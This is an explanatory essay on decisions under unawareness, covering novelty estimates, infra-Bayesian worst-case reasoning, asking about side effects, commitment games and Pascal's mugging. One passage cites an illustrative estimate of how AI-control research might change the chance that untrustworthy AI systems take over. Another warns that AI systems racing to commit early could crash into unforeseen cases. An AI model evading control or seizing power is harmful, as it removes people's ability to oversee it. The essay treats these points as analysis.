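Here T is the number of cases so far and k the number of different kinds among them. θ reflects how much novelty the person expected at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how strongly past novelties suggest more to come. Suppose a mechanic has seen 99 breakdowns of eight kinds. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is 5/100, or 5 per cent. If the 99 breakdowns had been of 20 kinds, the chance would be 11 per cent. Setting α = 0 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, and the chance is then 1 per cent in both cases.

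The formula assumes that the order in which things turn up carries no information. This is reasonable for worn-out cars but not for a saboteur who saves a new trick until it matters. A discovery can also raise or lower expectations of further discoveries. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, note that finding a new region of the Earth leaves less to find, while discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had asked before.

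A decision depends on payoffs as well as probabilities, and a catch-all event such as "something else happens" doesn't have a well-defined payoff. For the conservationist, "something else" might include the moth eating wheat, spreading a plant disease or feeding a rare bird. The average payoff depends on how likely each of these is, and someone who could work out those probabilities wouldn't need the catch-all.

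The event "everything else" is hard even to define. It means all possibilities minus the listed ones, but as Steele and Stefánsson point out, someone with limited awareness has no complete set to subtract from. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) formally represents such an event as one that includes everything a person can describe and possibly more. The person can't divide it any more finely than their language allows, and it may have no negation. For example, a trader who considers negative oil prices impossible has no statement that covers them, although prices briefly fell below zero early in the Covid pandemic.

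Karni and Vierø add that some bets on the unknown cannot be settled. Suppose someone promises to pay "a thing not on our list" if a ship arrives safely in India. If the ship arrives and nobody has discovered anything new, that person has nothing to pay with. Such a promise makes sense only for cases where something new is discovered.

They therefore give the unknown a utility only in those cases, and infer it from what people choose. Suppose reaching India is worth 10 and sinking is worth 0. The familiar route around Africa succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in sinking, so it is worth 8. Sailing west has a 50 per cent chance of reaching India, a 20 per cent chance of sinking and a 30 per cent chance of something unimagined, worth u. Sailing west is therefore worth 5 + 0.3u, which is more than 8 only if u is more than 10. A captain who sails west must value the unknown more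 than reaching India. This measures the captain's excitement about the unknown, but not whether it is justified.

The value assigned to unforeseen outcomes can determine whether a project seems worth doing. Steele and Stefánsson consider solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Suppose the foreseen outcomes have a total probability of 90 per cent and an average value of 5, and the unforeseen ones have a probability of 10 per cent and an average value of v. The project's expected value is then 4.5 + 0.1v, which is positive if v is above −45. But it would be hard to find evidence that v is −40 rather than −50.

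One response is to use a range of values and prefer an action only if it does better across the whole range. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies this to research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. In a deliberately made-up estimate, the research might lower the chance that such systems take over by two percentage points or raise it by one, perhaps by making companies complacent. DiGiovanni concludes that people who care impartially about all the consequences have no reason, on that basis, to choose one strategy over another. This approach avoids false precision but leaves the agent without a decision.

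The problem is much smaller where there is a record of earlier surprises, like the rower's failed trips, because the record shows roughly how bad surprises tend to be as well as how often they happen. There is no such record for actions that nobody has tried.

### Guarding against the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, deals with the missing part of a model without giving it a probability. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to predict everything the agent will observe, at least as a probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set H of complete probability distributions that agree on the described part and differ on the rest. The agent values a policy π by its expected utility under the worst member of the set:

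V(π,H) = min over μ in H of E[U | π, μ]

The agent acts as if an adversary picks μ after seeing the policy. If the agent is unsure which partial hypothesis is true, it gives each one a weight and chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum of worst-case values across the hypotheses.

Suppose a courier crosses a river every day and must choose between a bridge and a ferry before seeing either. The bridge is always open and worth 6. The ferry is quicker and worth 10, but if it isn't running the courier gets 0. The courier's hypothesis is that the ferry runs on even-numbered days, and it doesn't cover odd-numbered days. The best policy is to take the ferry on even days and the bridge on odd days, which guarantees an average of 8, compared with 6 for always taking the bridge and 5 for always taking the ferry.

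The guarantee holds whatever happens to the ferry on odd days, even if a rival bribes the captain. A courier who starts out unsure can also learn which partial hypotheses are true. Roughly, if early mistakes are recoverable, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least close to the worst-case value of the best policy for any true partial hypothesis it started with. An ordinary Bayesian agent normally gets such a guarantee only if one of its complete hypotheses is true, which is unrealistic when the environment is more complicated than the agent.

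If the agent updated by discarding the distributions that fit the evidence badly and taking the worst case again, it might abandon a plan that was best at the outset. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore keep extra terms that record how likely each distribution made the evidence and how much utility was at stake in the events that didn't happen.

The guarantee covers only what the hypothesis leaves unspecified. If the courier's hypothesis includes the assumption that the bridge is always open and the bridge collapses, the guarantee fails, as it would for any wrong model. A designer who never thinks of a collapse will probably include the bridge in the part of the world that the hypothesis describes.

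A hypothesis that leaves more unspecified makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the ferry runs on nine odd days out of ten. Always taking it would average 9.5 a day, so the courier loses 1.5 a day unless another of their hypotheses describes that pattern. If the hypothesis also lets the adversary decide what happens at the bridge, the bridge and the odd-day ferry both have a worst case of 0, and the rule doesn't favor either. In that case, if staying at home is worth 1 for certain, the courier never goes out on odd days.

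### Asking before changing something unfamiliar

In 2018, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed that an agent ask about possible side effects. Their agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it hasn't been told about. It treats the last group as forbidden until it asks. A side-effect penalty, by contrast, lets the agent make an unwelcome change if the reward is large enough.

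The agent doesn't need to ask about everything. It works out which plans could be best under some combination of answers, and only the features that those plans would change are worth a question. Suppose a house contains 30 unfamiliar features and a robot has three routes to its charger:

| Route | Time | Unfamiliar feature it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 minutes | Dirties the rug |
| Through the hall | 4 minutes | Leaves a door open |
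| Around the outside | 10 minutes | None |

The robot needs to ask at most two questions, and only one if it asks about the rug first and the answer is yes. The other 28 features don't matter for this task.

If the owner will answer only one question, the robot can choose the one that limits its worst possible regret, meaning the time it loses compared with knowing every answer. If it asks about the rug and the answer is no, it goes around the outside. The owner might have allowed it to leave the door open, so the robot could lose up to 6 minutes. If it asks about the door and the answer is no, the rug might have been fine, so the robot could lose up to 8 minutes. It should therefore ask about the rug.

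Finding the best questions gets harder as the number of relevant features grows. There are 15,504 ways to choose which five of 20 features to ask about. Zhang and colleagues' method finds a set of questions that minimises the worst regret, and is much faster than a more exhaustive search.

Asking takes up the owner's time, and if every route changes something unfamiliar, the robot can't move until somebody answers. An agent can sometimes settle a factual question by looking, as the softbot did when it listed a directory, but only a person can tell it whether a dirty rug is acceptable. The method also relies on the robot to predict which features its plans will change, so the robot will never ask about a vase that its model leaves out.

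### Commitments made too early

Being willing to revise also has a disadvantage when other agents respond to what one is committed to. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Our driver loses 10 in a crash, 1 by being the only one to swerve, and nothing if the opponent swerves. The opponent moves first and can predict what our driver will do, so the opponent swerves if our driver is committed to keeping going no matter what, but keeps going if our driver would swerve in response.

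An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best at the outset, even if another action looks better later. The updateless driver keeps going no matter what, which works until they meet a reckless opponent who never swerves. If the driver didn't consider such opponents when committing, they will keep going and crash. This could become a serious problem if AI systems race to commit first, because the earlier they commit, the less time they have to think of what might go wrong.

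Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for keeping the benefits of commitment without this blindness. When the driver becomes aware of a new possibility, they work out what probability they should have given it at the outset, and follow the policy that would have been best with that probability:

| Probability of a reckless opponent | Never swerve | Swerve if the opponent keeps going |
|---|---|---|
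| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 |

At 5 per cent, the driver keeps the commitment even when an opponent is driving straight at them, because it helps against ordinary opponents. They drop it at anything above 10 per cent.

One objection is that opponents can exploit this. Suppose the driver would settle on 20 per cent. An ordinary opponent who knows this can deliberately keep going to make the driver consider reckless opponents and swerve. The driver then loses 1 against someone who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver.

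Under a second version of the proposal, the driver never revises when doing so would make them exploitable. They then never swerve, and by their own revised estimate they expect to lose 2 when they could have lost 1. In general, no rule can be both optimal by the agent's revised probabilities and safe from this kind of exploitation. The proposal's supporters prefer the first version and accept the occasional loss, which seems right when the alternative is a crash.

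Reverse Bayesianism also leaves the revised probability undetermined, because it fixes only the ratios among the old possibilities. The driver has to judge whether the probability is 5 or 20 per cent, and the decision depends on that judgement.

### Being steered by suggestions

The exploitative opponent gains by suggesting a possibility to the driver, and similar tricks work on agents that use the other methods. Suppose the ferry owner tells the courier that the bridge might collapse. If the courier adds every suggestion to the set of things an adversary might do, the bridge now has a worse worst case than the ferry, so the courier takes the ferry, however unlikely a collapse seems. An agent that asks questions can end up asking about hundreds of features because someone told it they might matter. A resistant policy doesn't protect against these tricks, because it only stops people from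 gaining by withholding facts.

Pascal's mugging is the extreme case. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in 2009. A stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magical powers to save a quadrillion lives. The victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true. The expected gain is then 1,000 lives for $5, so an agent that maximises expected value pays. If the victim is more sceptical, the mugger can promise more lives. A general preference for simple hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the mugger can use a few symbols to write a number far larger than the penalty for the added complexity.

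One reply is to cap utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a million times as much as $5, a promise with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being kept can never justify paying the $5. But an agent close to the cap will value saving a trillion lives only slightly more than saving a billion.

Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability instead. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the probability we would otherwise give the mugger's claim should be multiplied by about 1/N. The expected number of lives then stays the same however many the mugger promises. But someone who really could affect a quadrillion lives would need an extraordinary amount of evidence to believe it.

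A simpler rule is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a machine has a million parts, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of causing an explosion. A designer who considers the parts one at a time would ignore them all, although the chance of at least one explosion is about 39 per cent.

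Paying might also cause a disaster, but this possibility cancels out the possible benefit only if the two match almost exactly. If the chance that paying saves a quadrillion lives is 1.1 in a trillion and the chance that it causes as many deaths is 1 in a trillion, paying still saves an expected 100 lives. DiGiovanni rejects a similar cancellation argument about unforeseen effects, arguing that not knowing which way a bias points is no reason to treat it as zero.

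Finally, the victim can choose a policy for all such requests. An agent that pays muggers will meet more of them, so it may do better to commit to refusing. This commitment has the same weakness as the driver's, since the agent will also refuse on the rare occasion when the claim is true.

Limiting utility looks like the most dependable of these replies, because it caps how much any promise can influence the agent, however large the number. It helps less against the ferry owner, who describes an ordinary accident with a believable probability. The better defence there is to ask what the speaker stands to gain and, where possible, to check the claim. The courier can inspect the bridge, but a mugger can choose a claim that nobody can test.
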